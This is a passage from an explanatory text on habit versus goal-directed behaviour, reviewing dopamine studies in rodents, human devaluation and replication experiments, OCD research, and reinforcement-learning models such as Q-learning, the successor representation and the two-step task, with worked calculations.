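Exposure to a drug that increases dopamine can have the reverse effect. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, Nelson and Killcross (2013) gave rats amphetamine for seven days, then left them drug-free for a week. These rats then formed a habit after an amount of training that normally leaves pressing goal-directed. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor, D1, during training prevented this. Blocking another type, D2, strengthened the habit, and the rats kept pressing even when it brought them the food they had learned to avoid. All the rats earned the same number of rewards, so differences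 in how often food had followed a press cannot explain the results.

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a dopamine signal in mice that could build stimulus-response links without carrying information about reward. The mice started each trial by poking their noses into a central port, which played a burst of overlapping tones. The reward was on one side if the tones were mostly low and on the other if they were mostly high.

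The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at its rear end, and in the ventral striatum, at its bottom. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with rewards and fell when an expected reward did not come. In the tail, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site and hardly responded to reward.

The signal in the tail was not simply a record of movement, because it depended on how predictable the movement was:

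- It shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and in how sharply the mice turned.
- It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound.
- It grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that nothing familiar predicted the mouse's next move.
- It did not change significantly when a reward was larger or smaller than expected.

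The researchers call this an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. Suppose that a low sound currently predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.6. If the mouse turns left, the error is:

1 − 0.6 = 0.4

Dopamine strengthens the link between the low sound and turning left, so the sound predicts the turn more strongly next time. Once the prediction has reached 0.95, another left turn produces an error of only 0.05, and the link barely changes. It has become a stable habit, and the size of the reward has played no part in the calculation. (The full equations belong with other learning algorithms.)

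Such a process would strengthen bad choices as readily as good ones, so in Greenstreet and colleagues' model it works alongside learning from reward. Reward prediction errors first lead the mouse to choose the correct side more often. Because the mouse then repeats that choice, action prediction errors make the choice more automatic. When the researchers simulated action prediction errors without reward learning, the model could not learn the task.

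They also tested whether the signal affects behaviour. Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum learned more slowly and never became as accurate. Stimulating dopamine there as the mice made a choice biased their later choices, but stimulating it at the time of the outcome did not. If the signal simply made an action feel rewarding, stimulation at the outcome should probably have biased later choices too.

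This partly revives the law of exercise, which Thorndike gave up after his line-drawing experiment. The new theory predicts some strengthening in that experiment too. Its supporters could reply that the blindfolded participants had no distinct stimulus to connect with each line length, unlike mice that hear a low or a high sound.

It is less clear whether the signal explains the habits that Yin and his colleagues studied. They damaged the dorsolateral striatum, and Greenstreet and colleagues found responses to reward in the rear of that region, just in front of the tail of the striatum. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* also reports that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum mostly followed outcomes and resembled errors in predicting the value of an action. Rats' lever-pressing habits may therefore depend on reward, unlike the mice's links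 between sounds and movements. The signal's insensitivity to reward size also does not prove that the behaviour it trains would persist after the reward is devalued. Researchers could check by training mice thoroughly with dopamine in the tail of the striatum either intact or reduced, letting them drink their fill, and then testing their choices without reward.

*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reported another dopamine signal that does not require reward. Rats first learned that one neutral stimulus predicted another, and only later that the second stimulus predicted a reward. In both the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum, dopamine signaled errors in predicting the neutral stimuli as well as reward. Learning the link between neutral stimuli before any reward is close to Tolman's latent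 learning. Dopamine signals that do not require reward could therefore contribute to knowledge of outcomes in one part of the striatum and to habits in another.

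## People trained for days on a key press

Because researchers cannot damage a healthy person's brain to test whether a practised action is a habit, they can instead train people for different lengths of time and then devalue the reward, as Adams did with his rats. A 2009 experiment of this kind found that extra training made people less sensitive to devaluation. Several attempts to replicate this result have failed, and psychologists disagree about why.

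### Three days of pressing for snacks

In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (2009), Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty scanned the brains of hungry people as they pressed keys for M&Ms and corn chips. A patterned image on the screen signalled which snack was available, and a diagram showed which key to press. People could press as often as they liked. They earned snacks on an interval schedule averaging 10 seconds and ate them after leaving the scanner.

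One group trained for two eight-minute sessions on a single day. The other trained for four sessions a day over three days, six times as much practice. Each person then ate one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and returned to the scanner for a three-minute test in which no snacks arrived.

The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten than for the other one, while the three-day group kept pressing for both. This difference seemed to come from the amount of practice, because the two groups had pressed at similar rates at the end of training and, according to their ratings, the snack had lost a similar amount of appeal for both.

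The scans were consistent with this result. As the three-day group practised, the images produced a growing response in the rear of the right putamen, which probably corresponds to the dorsolateral striatum in rats. But the test was too short to analyse, so the scans cover only training and do not show that this region kept people pressing during the test. The groups were also small, with 16 people in one and 15 in the other in the main analysis, which excluded one person with an unusual score. The results held when that person was included.

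### Five experiments that found no effect of practice

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five attempts to produce habits through practice. In each, they devalued one outcome and left another unchanged.

| People | What responding did | Less training | More training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Prevented a shock to one wrist | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | The experimenters disconnected the electrode |
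| 72 | Prevented a loud noise in one ear | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenters removed the earpiece |
| 43 | Earned pictures of coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
| 64 | Earned M&Ms or corn chips | 1 day | 3 days | People ate their fill |
| 51 | Earned M&Ms or popcorn | 1 day | 3 days | People ate their fill |

In the shock experiment, a white square on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist. The participant could cancel the shock by pressing the left foot pedal within 750 milliseconds, and the right side worked the same way. After training, the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the participant that no more shocks would reach it. People cut their responses on that side by 74% on average, compared with 2% on the other side. Those trained with 33 trials per signal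 adjusted about as well as those trained with two.

In the noise experiment, people with 48 trials per signal seemed slightly less sensitive to devaluation than people with four, which hints at a habit. But people with 96 trials, spread over two days, were no less sensitive than people with four, although they should have had the strongest habit. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* also found that five times as much avoidance training, all in one session, did not increase habitual responding.

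These avoidance experiments involved little practice by the standards of animal research. Even Adams's briefly trained rats had made 100 presses for food. The snack experiments are harder to dismiss for lack of practice. In New York, the one-day group averaged about 1,900 presses and the three-day group about 8,600. In Amsterdam, the averages were about 2,100 and 11,400. In both cities, both groups pressed less for the snack they had eaten, and the extra training made no clear difference. The researchers calculated that the data supported a model with no effect of training on devaluation nearly four times as strongly as a model with one, which statisticians consider moderate evidence.

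The Amsterdam participants also answered questions about how automatic their pressing felt. The three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". An action can evidently come to feel more automatic without becoming less sensitive to its outcome.

De Wit and colleagues mention two differences that might explain why Tricomi's result was not repeated. Tricomi's participants were in a noisy and possibly stressful scanner, which could have encouraged habits. Also, De Wit's participants were reminded every day that they could stop pressing if they did not want more snacks, but Tricomi's were reminded only on the first day. Her one-day group therefore took the test soon after the reminder, and her three-day group two days later. The groups may have differed because some people had forgotten the reminder, even if practice had no effect.

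Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) repeated the snack experiment in several laboratories for *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*. All three researchers from the original experiment took part. Gera and colleagues then ran it again inside a scanner for *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, with 62 people trained for three days and 61 for one. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reports that in both studies devaluation reduced pressing about equally after one day and after three, so the scanner alone cannot explain the original finding.

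### A habit in one day, or a snack still worth having

People in these later studies differed widely in how much they adjusted to devaluation. Pool's and Gera's teams sorted participants by this measure. Most people in both training groups had hardly adjusted, and a minority who had adjusted a great deal accounted for the average drop. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits very readily. If many people already have a habit after one day, two more days of training can add little.

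Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that most of these people had no habit and were still trying to earn the snack. Participants knew they would not have to eat what they earned during the test. They might have wanted to save it for later, or assumed that earning more meant they were doing well. Some may have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed or wanted to go home. Others may have pressed because they were bored. In an earlier study by Hogarth and Chase, smokers who had smoked their fill kept working for cigarettes, knowing that they would want them again.

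Eating one snack can also make the other less appealing. If a person wants both snacks a little less, they will press similarly for both, just as they would if they were ignoring devaluation. The researchers had checked that the eaten snack became less pleasant on average, but this may not have happened for every person.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also argue that such a fast-learning habit system would be harmful, because it would lock people into actions before they knew whether their surroundings were stable. This argument is fairly weak, because the brain could form stimulus-response links at once and let them control behaviour only when they were strong, as some of the rat evidence suggests. It is harder to explain why six times as much practice would not strengthen the link. For the one-day account to be right, habits would have to reach full strength, or close to it, in about a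 quarter of an hour of training.

### Replacing the snack with money

To make devaluation more reliable, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. In their study, 107 students in Málaga pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount and could add up to €15. Fifty-five students trained for two blocks on one day, and 52 trained for 12 blocks over three days. They then read a message about a crisis in which, for example, every new gold bar would reduce their money. The students rated how pleasant they found each outcome and took a test in which neither outcome appeared.

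Both groups pressed much less for the outcome that now cost money. They did not differ reliably in how much they adjusted, but the evidence that practice had no effect was weak. A model without a practice effect was only about 1.6 times better supported than a model with one.

The researchers had predicted that everyone would belong to a single goal-directed group. Their analysis instead found two groups, one of 71 people who adjusted strongly and one of 36 who adjusted less. Most people in the second group still pressed less for the devalued outcome, and on average the group adjusted about as much as the "sensitive" people in the earlier studies. The strongly adjusting group included 40 of the 52 students with more training (77%) and 31 of the 55 with less (56%), the opposite of what one would expect if practice created habits.

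The percentages need some caution because of how the researchers measured adjustment:

adjustment = change in pressing for the valued outcome − change in pressing for the devalued outcome

Suppose one person presses four times a second for each outcome during training. In the test, this person continues at the same rate for diamonds and stops pressing for gold:

adjustment = 0 − (−4) = 4

A slower person who presses 0.5 times a second and also stops completely for gold scores only 0.5. Both have responded perfectly to devaluation, but the slower one may be classed as "insensitive". Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found such cases, including people who never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test. The students with more training also pressed faster overall, which would tend to raise their scores and could account for some of the difference between 77% and 56%. Dividing each person's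 change by their earlier rate of pressing would largely avoid the problem, though the result would be unreliable for people who had barely pressed.

The ratings support the researchers' explanation more directly. Students who still found the devalued outcome relatively pleasant adjusted their pressing less, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the data from the two earlier snack studies. Loss of pleasantness correlated with adjustment at 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. The drop in people's hunger did not predict their pressing.

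These correlations are in the right direction but small. A correlation of 0.20 means that one measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other (0.20² = 0.04), though the true relationship could be stronger because a single rating is a crude measure of what someone wants. The reanalysis shows that weak devaluation explains some of the persistence, but not how much. The money experiment also had no comparison group that worked for snacks. It changed both the reward and the method of devaluation, and a written warning about losing money may encourage deliberate thought more than a full stomach does. A study that randomly assigned people to snacks or money, and had them rate each outcome before and after devaluation, would separate these possibilities better.

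### Rewards for not pressing

Giving people a reason to stop pressing avoids the problem of changing what they want. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) did this in three experiments, which they report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. A shape appeared on the screen, and in each second the participant could press a key or wait. During training, a press had a 0.6 chance of producing coins, and waiting produced nothing:

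contingency = 0.6 − 0 = 0.6

In the test, a press was as likely to produce coins as before, but a second without a press now had a 0.9 chance:

contingency = 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3

Someone who pressed in every second of a two-minute block would earn coins about 72 times, compared with about 108 times for someone who never pressed. The coins were still just as desirable, so a person who understood the new rule should have stopped pressing.

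Each participant practised with two shapes over three days, one of them about four times as much as the other. The table gives the share of seconds in which people pressed:

| People | Less practised shape, training | Less practised shape, test | More practised shape, training | More practised shape, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% | 36% | 90% | 38% |
| 57 | 88% | 63% | 92% | 62% |
| 147 | 91% | 38% | 91% | 40% |

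Extra practice made almost no difference in any of the three experiments. In the first, people seemed slightly more persistent with the practised shape when the researchers looked only at each person's first test. They ran the largest experiment partly to check this, and the difference disappeared.

People pressed more during the test in the second experiment than in the other two, where they had already encountered the reversed rule on the first day, with a third shape. People in those two experiments may have given up sooner on the third day because they knew the rule could change.

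Participants also rated how much pressing caused or prevented the coins. In all three experiments, the people who kept pressing were those who still thought it helped. Molinero and colleagues reasonably describe this as goal-directed behaviour based on a false belief, because these people wanted coins and did what they thought would produce them.

Coins continued to arrive during this test, so people could learn from them, a weakness that a devaluation test avoids. Even a habit learner would come to press less, because the coins that arrived during pauses would strengthen waiting. The results show that practice did not make people slower to change, but some of those who changed may have done so without thinking about what pressing caused.

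### Making people answer before they are ready

People could respond at their own pace in the snack and money tests and in Molinero's tests with coins. If a practised stimulus triggers an old response, someone who isn't rushed may notice that it is wrong and hold it back. Their behaviour would then look perfectly goal-directed even though a habit had formed.

Hardwick and colleagues found a way round this with a forced-response test, which Vázquez-Millán and colleagues and Molinero and colleagues both describe. It works as follows:

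1. People learn which key to press for each of four stimuli. Some practise in a single session and others on four consecutive days.
2. The experimenters change the correct keys for two of the stimuli, and people learn the new rule.
3. In the test, people have to respond at a set moment. The experimenters vary how long before that moment the stimulus appears, and so how long people have to prepare.

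When people had roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, they often pressed the key that used to be correct, and did so more after four days of practice than after one session. With more time, the effect of practice disappeared. People who could follow the new rule could therefore still make the old response when rushed.

This is better evidence of a habit than a failure to stop. Someone who was guessing or had not understood the task should make various mistakes, whereas a stimulus-response link should produce one particular mistake, at a particular time, and more often with practice.

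Hardwick and colleagues changed which key was correct but left the value of the outcome alone. Their test shows that an old link between stimulus and response survives, but not that people will act on it when they no longer want the outcome. An experiment by Luque and colleagues comes closer to the usual definition of a habit. After three days of training, people chose correctly in a devaluation test, but under a time limit of 500 milliseconds or less they were slower to do so when the old response was well practised. This delay disappeared when they had four seconds to respond. The old response seems to have competed with the new one, delaying it but not preventing it, which fits the idea from the lesion studies that both kinds of control operate at once.

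Time pressure alone may not be enough to reveal habits. When de Wit and colleagues tested people who had earned pictures of coins, they showed each stimulus for only a second, and extra practice still made no difference. After their Amsterdam snack experiment, they showed each image for only 800 milliseconds and told people to respond only for the snack they preferred. Out of 27 chances, people pressed about 22 times for that snack and fewer than three times for the other, whether they had trained for one day or three. The time limits may have been too long. In both tests, people also only had to withhold a response, whereas Hardwick's participants had to replace one response with another. Du and Haith argue that choosing which response to make becomes habitual more easily than starting to respond. If they are right, tests in which the correct answer is to do nothing will miss many habits.

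*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that extra training had a reliable effect in a maze task when the researchers analyzed people's early responses separately. The effect remained when they removed most of the steps from each trial, a change they had expected to make habits harder to detect. This adds to the evidence that practice creates stimulus-response links in people, and that they show mainly in fast responses.

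Laboratory training may also be too short. One diary study found that people took an average of 66 days to form a new everyday habit, with a range from 18 to 254. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* attributes the difference between animal and human results partly to human experiments packing practice into a few sessions in an unfamiliar room. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues cite, people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room, which suggests that the surroundings made the difference. But people had reported their own habits, and the researchers had not controlled how those habits formed.

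### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often repeat actions, such as washing or checking, that they know to be excessive. If these compulsions are overly strong habits, patients should be slow to stop an action that no longer serves a purpose. Claire Gillan, who also co-wrote the five-experiment paper, and her colleagues tested this using shocks and foot pedals.

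After three trials with each signal, patients and healthy people did equally well when the experimenters disconnected one electrode. After 30 more trials per signal, the patients made more unnecessary responses than the healthy people, which suggested that patients form habits faster.

Later findings suggested a different explanation. In a follow-up with brain scans, patients again responded more to the signal for the disconnected shock, and these responses were associated with unusually high activity in the caudate, a part of the striatum linked to goal-directed control. The researchers found no difference in the putamen, which they associate with habits. In a separate task with points, patients' mistakes were related to how well they knew what each response earned, not to how well they knew which response went with each stimulus. De Wit and colleagues therefore think the patients' main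 difficulty is weak goal-directed control. Practice may create similar habits in everyone, but healthy people are better at overriding them.

An invented example shows why the devaluation test cannot decide between these explanations. Suppose a person continues to respond whenever the pull of the habit is greater than the strength of goal-directed control:

| Person | Pull of the habit | Strength of goal-directed control | After devaluation |
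|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 4 | 6 | Stops |
| Patient with a strong habit | 8 | 6 | Continues |
| Patient with weak goal-directed control | 4 | 2 | Continues |

The two patients behave identically but have different problems, and might need different treatment. One would benefit from breaking the link between the situation and the response, perhaps by avoiding the situation, and the other from help keeping in mind what an action achieves.

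The scans are only indirect evidence that goal-directed control is weak. High activity in the caudate could mean that the region is working badly, or that patients are trying harder to control themselves. Finding no difference in the putamen is also weak evidence that none exists.

Vaghi and colleagues tested patients by changing how much a press affected the chance of a reward. Patients judged these chances as accurately as healthy people did, but pressed more than healthy people when pressing made little difference. The researchers took this as a sign that habits were overriding what the patients knew. Molinero and colleagues disagree, because the extra pressing occurred mainly when a press still slightly raised the chance of a reward. If pressing has no downside, someone who wants as many rewards as possible should keep pressing. Extra pressing would have been stronger evidence of habit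 if it had occurred when pressing reduced the rewards.

Longer training has not settled the matter either. In *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, patients and healthy people practised sequences of movements over 30 days, until they could perform them automatically. According to the paper's reviewers, the task could not test whether people would keep performing the sequences after the outcome was devalued.

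### Defining a habit by what fails to change

Gillan's results illustrate a general objection to the devaluation test. Researchers identify goal-directed control when a person changes what they do in response to a change in the outcome's value, but they infer habit only from the absence of that response. As de Wit and colleagues put it, the test defines the two "reciprocally", so it cannot distinguish more of one from less of the other.

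A person's behavior may also fail to change for reasons unrelated to the balance between goals and habits. In the experiments above, people kept pressing because they still liked the outcome or believed that pressing helped, and some counted as insensitive only because they had pressed so little from the start. Outcome-specific transfer may also have played a part, since each image on the screen signalled a particular snack. De Wit and colleagues report that this effect persists after devaluation in people, as it does in rats, even after very little training.

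The objection also applies to the rat experiments, but less severely. Experimenters can confirm that a rat refuses the food, and they can check their conclusions against the effects of lesions. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum makes rats more sensitive to devaluation, which would be hard to explain if persistence were only a lack of goal-directed control. The comparable human evidence is correlational. For example, people with stronger connections between the caudate and the lower inner part of the frontal lobes do better on a devaluation task, while those with stronger connections between the putamen and the premotor cortex do worse.

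Vázquez-Millán and colleagues propose instead that a valid measure of habit should increase with practice. This check would rule out the snack task, but it could also make the reasoning circular. If researchers reject every test that shows no effect of practice, they can never discover that practice has less effect than the theory claims. Some rats remain goal-directed after long training, so the theory should be open to doubt in people too.

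Forced-response testing partly avoids the objection because it measures a specific old response. To combine it with devaluation, experimenters could train people to press one of several keys for each reward, then attach a penalty to one reward and require a different key whenever its stimulus appears. Before the rushed test, they would check that each person knew the new rule and no longer wanted the penalized reward. If people still pressed the old key when rushed, and did so more often after longer practice, lingering desire for the reward or confusion about the rule could not easily explain it. The two-step task is another attempt to measure each kind of control separately, with one estimate for planning and another for reliance on stored values.

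## Planned and stored values in reinforcement learning

The two-step task comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn from reward which actions to take. Researchers in this field call the learner an agent, and they have to specify exactly what it stores. They can use their equations to work out how the agent would behave in a devaluation experiment.

A state is an agent's situation, such as being in front of a lever. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. A model-free agent looks up stored values, whereas a model-based agent calculates them when it needs them.

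### The stored value

A standard model-free method is Q-learning. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, write it in two lines:

*δ* = *R*(*s′*) + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *ηδ*

The symbols mean:

- *s* is the present state, *a* is the action the agent takes, and *s′* is the state that follows.
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the stored value of taking action *a* in state *s*.
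- *R*(*s′*) is the reward in the new state.
- max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest stored value among the actions available in the new state.
- *γ* (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- *δ* (delta) is the prediction error, the gap between how things turned out and the value the agent had stored.
- *η* (eta) is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the agent corrects each time.

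Suppose that every press of the lever produces a pellet worth 1, that the trial then ends, and that the learning rate is 0.1. No further action follows the pellet, so the term with *γ* is 0:

new *Q* = *Q* + 0.1 × (1 − *Q*)

If the stored value starts at 0, it is 0.1 after one press and 0.19 after two. After *n* presses it is 1 − 0.9*ⁿ*, which is about 0.65 after 10 presses and 0.995 after 50. The agent keeps only this number, which does not record that the reward was a pellet.

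### The planned value

A model-based agent stores two kinds of fact. It estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state, and it separately estimates how good each state is. When it has to choose, it combines them:

planned value of *a* = sum over *s′* of *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [*R*(*s′*) + *γV*(*s′*)]

*T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the estimated probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to *s′*, and *V*(*s′*) is the value of the best the agent can do from there. If the agent has learned that a press always produces a pellet, the calculation for the lever is:

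1 × (1 + 0) = 1

### Devaluation on paper

The experimenter now removes the lever and pairs the pellets with illness until they are worth 0. Both agents can learn this by eating pellets. The planner then calculates the value of pressing as 1 × 0 = 0 before it has pressed the lever again. The model-free agent still has its old value for pressing, because its update changes only the value of an action it has just taken.

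During the extinction test, each unrewarded press removes a tenth of the stored value:

| Presses in training | Stored value before devaluation | Stored value just after devaluation | Stored value after ten unrewarded test presses | Planned value just after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.35 | 0 |

A model-free agent that still liked pellets would show the same fall from 0.995 to 0.35, so the illness that devalues the pellets does not cause the fall.

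The equation also explains how a rat can press steadily through the extinction test but stop soon after the pellets return. If the pellets have become unpleasant enough to be worth −1 and pressing produces them again, the stored value drops from 0.995 to just below 0 in seven presses. In extinction, the value can approach 0 but never fall below it.

It is harder to explain why Adams's rats responded to devaluation after 100 presses but not after 500. A purely model-free agent ignores devaluation as completely after 10 presses as after 50, and with a learning rate of 0.1 its stored value is practically 1 after either 100 or 500. An agent that only plans would respond to devaluation after any amount of training. To explain Adams's result, the theory needs both kinds of control and a rule for switching between them.

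### Switching by uncertainty

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain uses whichever estimate of an action's value, planned or stored, is less uncertain. In their model, each controller has a distribution of possible values for an action as well as a best estimate. The variance of the distribution measures the controller's uncertainty, and the agent acts on the estimate with the smaller variance.

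In an invented example, the planner estimates the value of pressing at 0.90 with a variance of 0.02, and the stored value is 0.85 with a variance of 0.03. The agent uses the planner's estimate because its variance is lower. After more training, the variance has fallen to 0.010 for the planner's estimate and 0.006 for the stored value, so the agent switches to the stored value and its pressing no longer responds to devaluation.

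The two variances fall at different speeds because the controllers use experience differently. A planner can apply a new fact to every action it affects. A stored value is often updated from other stored values, as in the term with *γ*, and these may still be wrong. New information about the food therefore takes several trials to affect the stored values of earlier actions in a sequence, so the planner's estimates are more certain at first.

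Even after practice, however, a planner has to evaluate an action by searching through what might follow, and in a complicated task it must take shortcuts. Daw, Niv and Dayan assume that every step of this search adds some error, while looking up a stored value adds none.

In one simulation, a rat had to press a lever and then enter a food tray. Early in training, planning controlled both actions. With practice, stored values came to control the lever press, while planning still controlled entering the tray, which was one step closer to the food. When two actions earned two different foods, planning controlled behavior throughout. This happened because the rat's experience was spread over more possibilities, and having less information about each one reduces the accuracy of stored values more than that of planning.

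These results resemble several findings from rats. Long practice with one lever can produce a habit, Kosaki and Dickinson's rats trained with two levers remained goal-directed, and Killcross and Coutureau's rats visited the tray less after devaluation even when their pressing did not change. The theory also gives a reason for having habits, since both controllers select actions to obtain the same rewards and stored values are sometimes more accurate than planned ones.

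Habits take over in the model only because the planner's search is assumed to introduce error. Without that error, the planner would always be at least as certain as the habit system. The assumption is reasonable for a long maze but less obviously so for a lever and a tray a few centimetres apart. Tray visits may also be Pavlovian responses, in which case their sensitivity to devaluation would not be evidence of planning. The simulations consist of separate trials with no clock, so they do not cover the difference between ratio and interval schedules.

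In Dickinson and Balleine's account of incentive learning, a rat must taste a food again after illness because its goal system has no other way to learn the new value. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest instead that tasting the food again makes the planner more certain, which helps it take control from the stored value. Their theory makes the unusual prediction that rats without a working habit system should stop pressing after one illness without tasting the food again. On Dickinson and Balleine's account, these rats would still need the second taste. Damaging the dorsolateral striatum before a single illness would therefore be a good way to compare the theories.

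### Storing predictions instead of values

An agent can also pass the devaluation test without searching ahead. In 1993 Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each future state:

*M*(*s*, *x*) = expected number of future visits to state *x*, starting from *s*, with later visits counting for less

The agent keeps the worth of each state, *R*(*x*), in a separate list. It gets the value of its present state by multiplying and adding:

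value of *s* = sum over *x* of *M*(*s*, *x*) × *R*(*x*)

The agent learns *M* with almost the same update as Q-learning, except that the prediction error is the difference between expected and actual visits and does not involve reward.

Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door to a side room, where the rat finds a pellet. With *γ* at 0.9, the agent counts the visit to the room as 1 and the visit to the pellet, one step later, as 0.9. The room itself is worth nothing, so the value of being at the lever, for a rat that always presses, is:

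(1 × 0) + (0.9 × 1) = 0.9

If the pellet loses its value, the agent changes the last number to 0, and the total immediately becomes 0. The agent does not have to simulate opening the door and walking through the room.

The successor representation adapts poorly when the route to a reward changes. The experimenter could place the rat directly in the side room and let it discover that the pellets are gone. A planner would combine two facts, that the lever leads to the room and that the room no longer leads to a pellet, and would stop pressing. The successor representation has stored the link from lever to pellet as a single entry, 0.9. Time in the room corrects the room's entry but not the lever's, which changes only after the rat has started from the lever again.

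| What the agent stores | The pellet loses its value | The pellet disappears from the side room |
|---|---|---|
| One value for each action | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing |
| Expected visits to each state | Stops | Keeps pressing |
| What each step leads to | Stops | Stops |

According to Mugan and colleagues, this method chooses about as efficiently as a model-free agent and keeps part of a planner's flexibility. A rat that stops pressing after devaluation might be using it. The rat would still meet Heyes and Dickinson's criterion for goal-directed action, because it would be combining a prediction about the pellet with the pellet's current value. Stopping after devaluation therefore shows that a learner has stored something about the outcome, but not that it plans step by step. Changing the route while the rat is away from the lever would test whether it does.

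### Habits without values

Q-learning is also a questionable model of habit. The habit in Moors's formula contains no value, whereas a Q-learning agent compares the values of its actions and picks a good one. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits store no values at all, and grow only because the animal repeats an action:

new *H*(*s*, *a*) = *H*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*c* − *H*(*s*, *a*)]

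*H*(*s*, *a*) is the strength of the habit of doing *a* in state *s*, and *α* (alpha) is a learning rate. The number *c* is 1 if the animal has just done *a* and 0 if it has done something else. The part in brackets is the action prediction error that Greenstreet and colleagues think they found in mouse dopamine.

With *α* at 0.1, fifty presses produce a habit strength of 0.995, the same as the stored value after fifty pellets. The two come apart in extinction:

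| | After 50 rewarded presses | After ten more presses without reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value of pressing | 0.995 | 0.35 |
| Value-free habit strength | 0.995 | 0.998 |

When a rat presses the lever without reward, the stored value of pressing falls. A value-free habit, by contrast, grows stronger with each press, rewarded or not, and weakens only when the rat does something else. Rats do stop pressing in extinction, so if the habit is value-free, another process has to interrupt the pressing. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig combine habits with a goal-directed controller, which initially selects useful actions and can detect that the pellets have stopped.

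This suggests a test with rats that have lost goal-directed control, for example through damage to the rear dorsomedial striatum. If their remaining habits are value-free, they should be very slow to stop pressing a lever that no longer brings a reward. If they are using stored values, they should stop about as fast as healthy rats with a habit.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, reach a similar kind of habit from a different starting point. Their agent has two neural networks, one that chooses its actions and a simpler one that learns to imitate those choices. Training maximises:

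expected reward − *λ* × (complexity of the simple network + difference between the two networks' choices)

The number *λ* (lambda) sets how much simplicity matters compared with reward. The agent does best if the simple network can reproduce most of its behaviour, so that the other network rarely has to depart from the simple network's choices.

In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places the agent should go to, and one place was the destination more often. Both networks received the cue, but the simple one learned to ignore it. When the researchers removed the more flexible network, the agent always went to the more common destination. People with frontal damage make a similar mistake when they set out for a new place and end up somewhere familiar. The simulation shows that habits can arise from a pressure to keep behaviour simple, though it doesn't show that brains are under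 that pressure.

### Two meanings of "model-based"

In this section, an agent is model-based if it predicts which states its actions lead to and evaluates those states when it chooses. Rolls calls his own theory of reward model-based for a different reason: in his account, the brain predicts a reward and corrects the prediction when the outcome differs. That is not enough to meet the definition used here, because Q-learning, which is model-free, also corrects its predictions, with *δ* as the size of the correction. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe model-free learning as learning values through prediction errors.

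The term "model-based" is easier to justify for Rolls's reversal experiments, because his monkeys seem to follow a rule, which is knowledge about how the task works. Some researchers count any use of such knowledge as model-based, even when there is no sequence of steps to plan. Others, including Daw, reserve the term for reasoning through a sequence. The monkeys' behavior could therefore be model-based in the broad sense without being goal-directed.

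### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one measurement for each animal, usually taken over a few minutes. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, wanted a task that would separate planning from stored values on every trial. Seventeen adults completed 201 trials each in a brain scanner. A trial went as follows:

1. The person chose between two options, here called left and right.
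2. Left led to one coloured screen on 70% of trials and to a different one on the other 30%. Right did the reverse. These chances stayed the same throughout.
3. The new screen offered another two options, each with its own chance of paying money. The four chances drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

Suppose choosing left usually leads to a blue screen and choosing right usually leads to a green one. On one trial a person chooses left, happens to get the green screen, and wins money there. If the person relies on stored values, they will be more likely to choose left again, because left ended in a reward. If they plan, they will be more likely to choose right, because right usually leads to the green screen, where they won.

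The numbers are easy to work out. Let every value start at 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.2. The win raises the value of the green screen's best option to 0.6. The planner then calculates:

left = (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.53

right = (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.57

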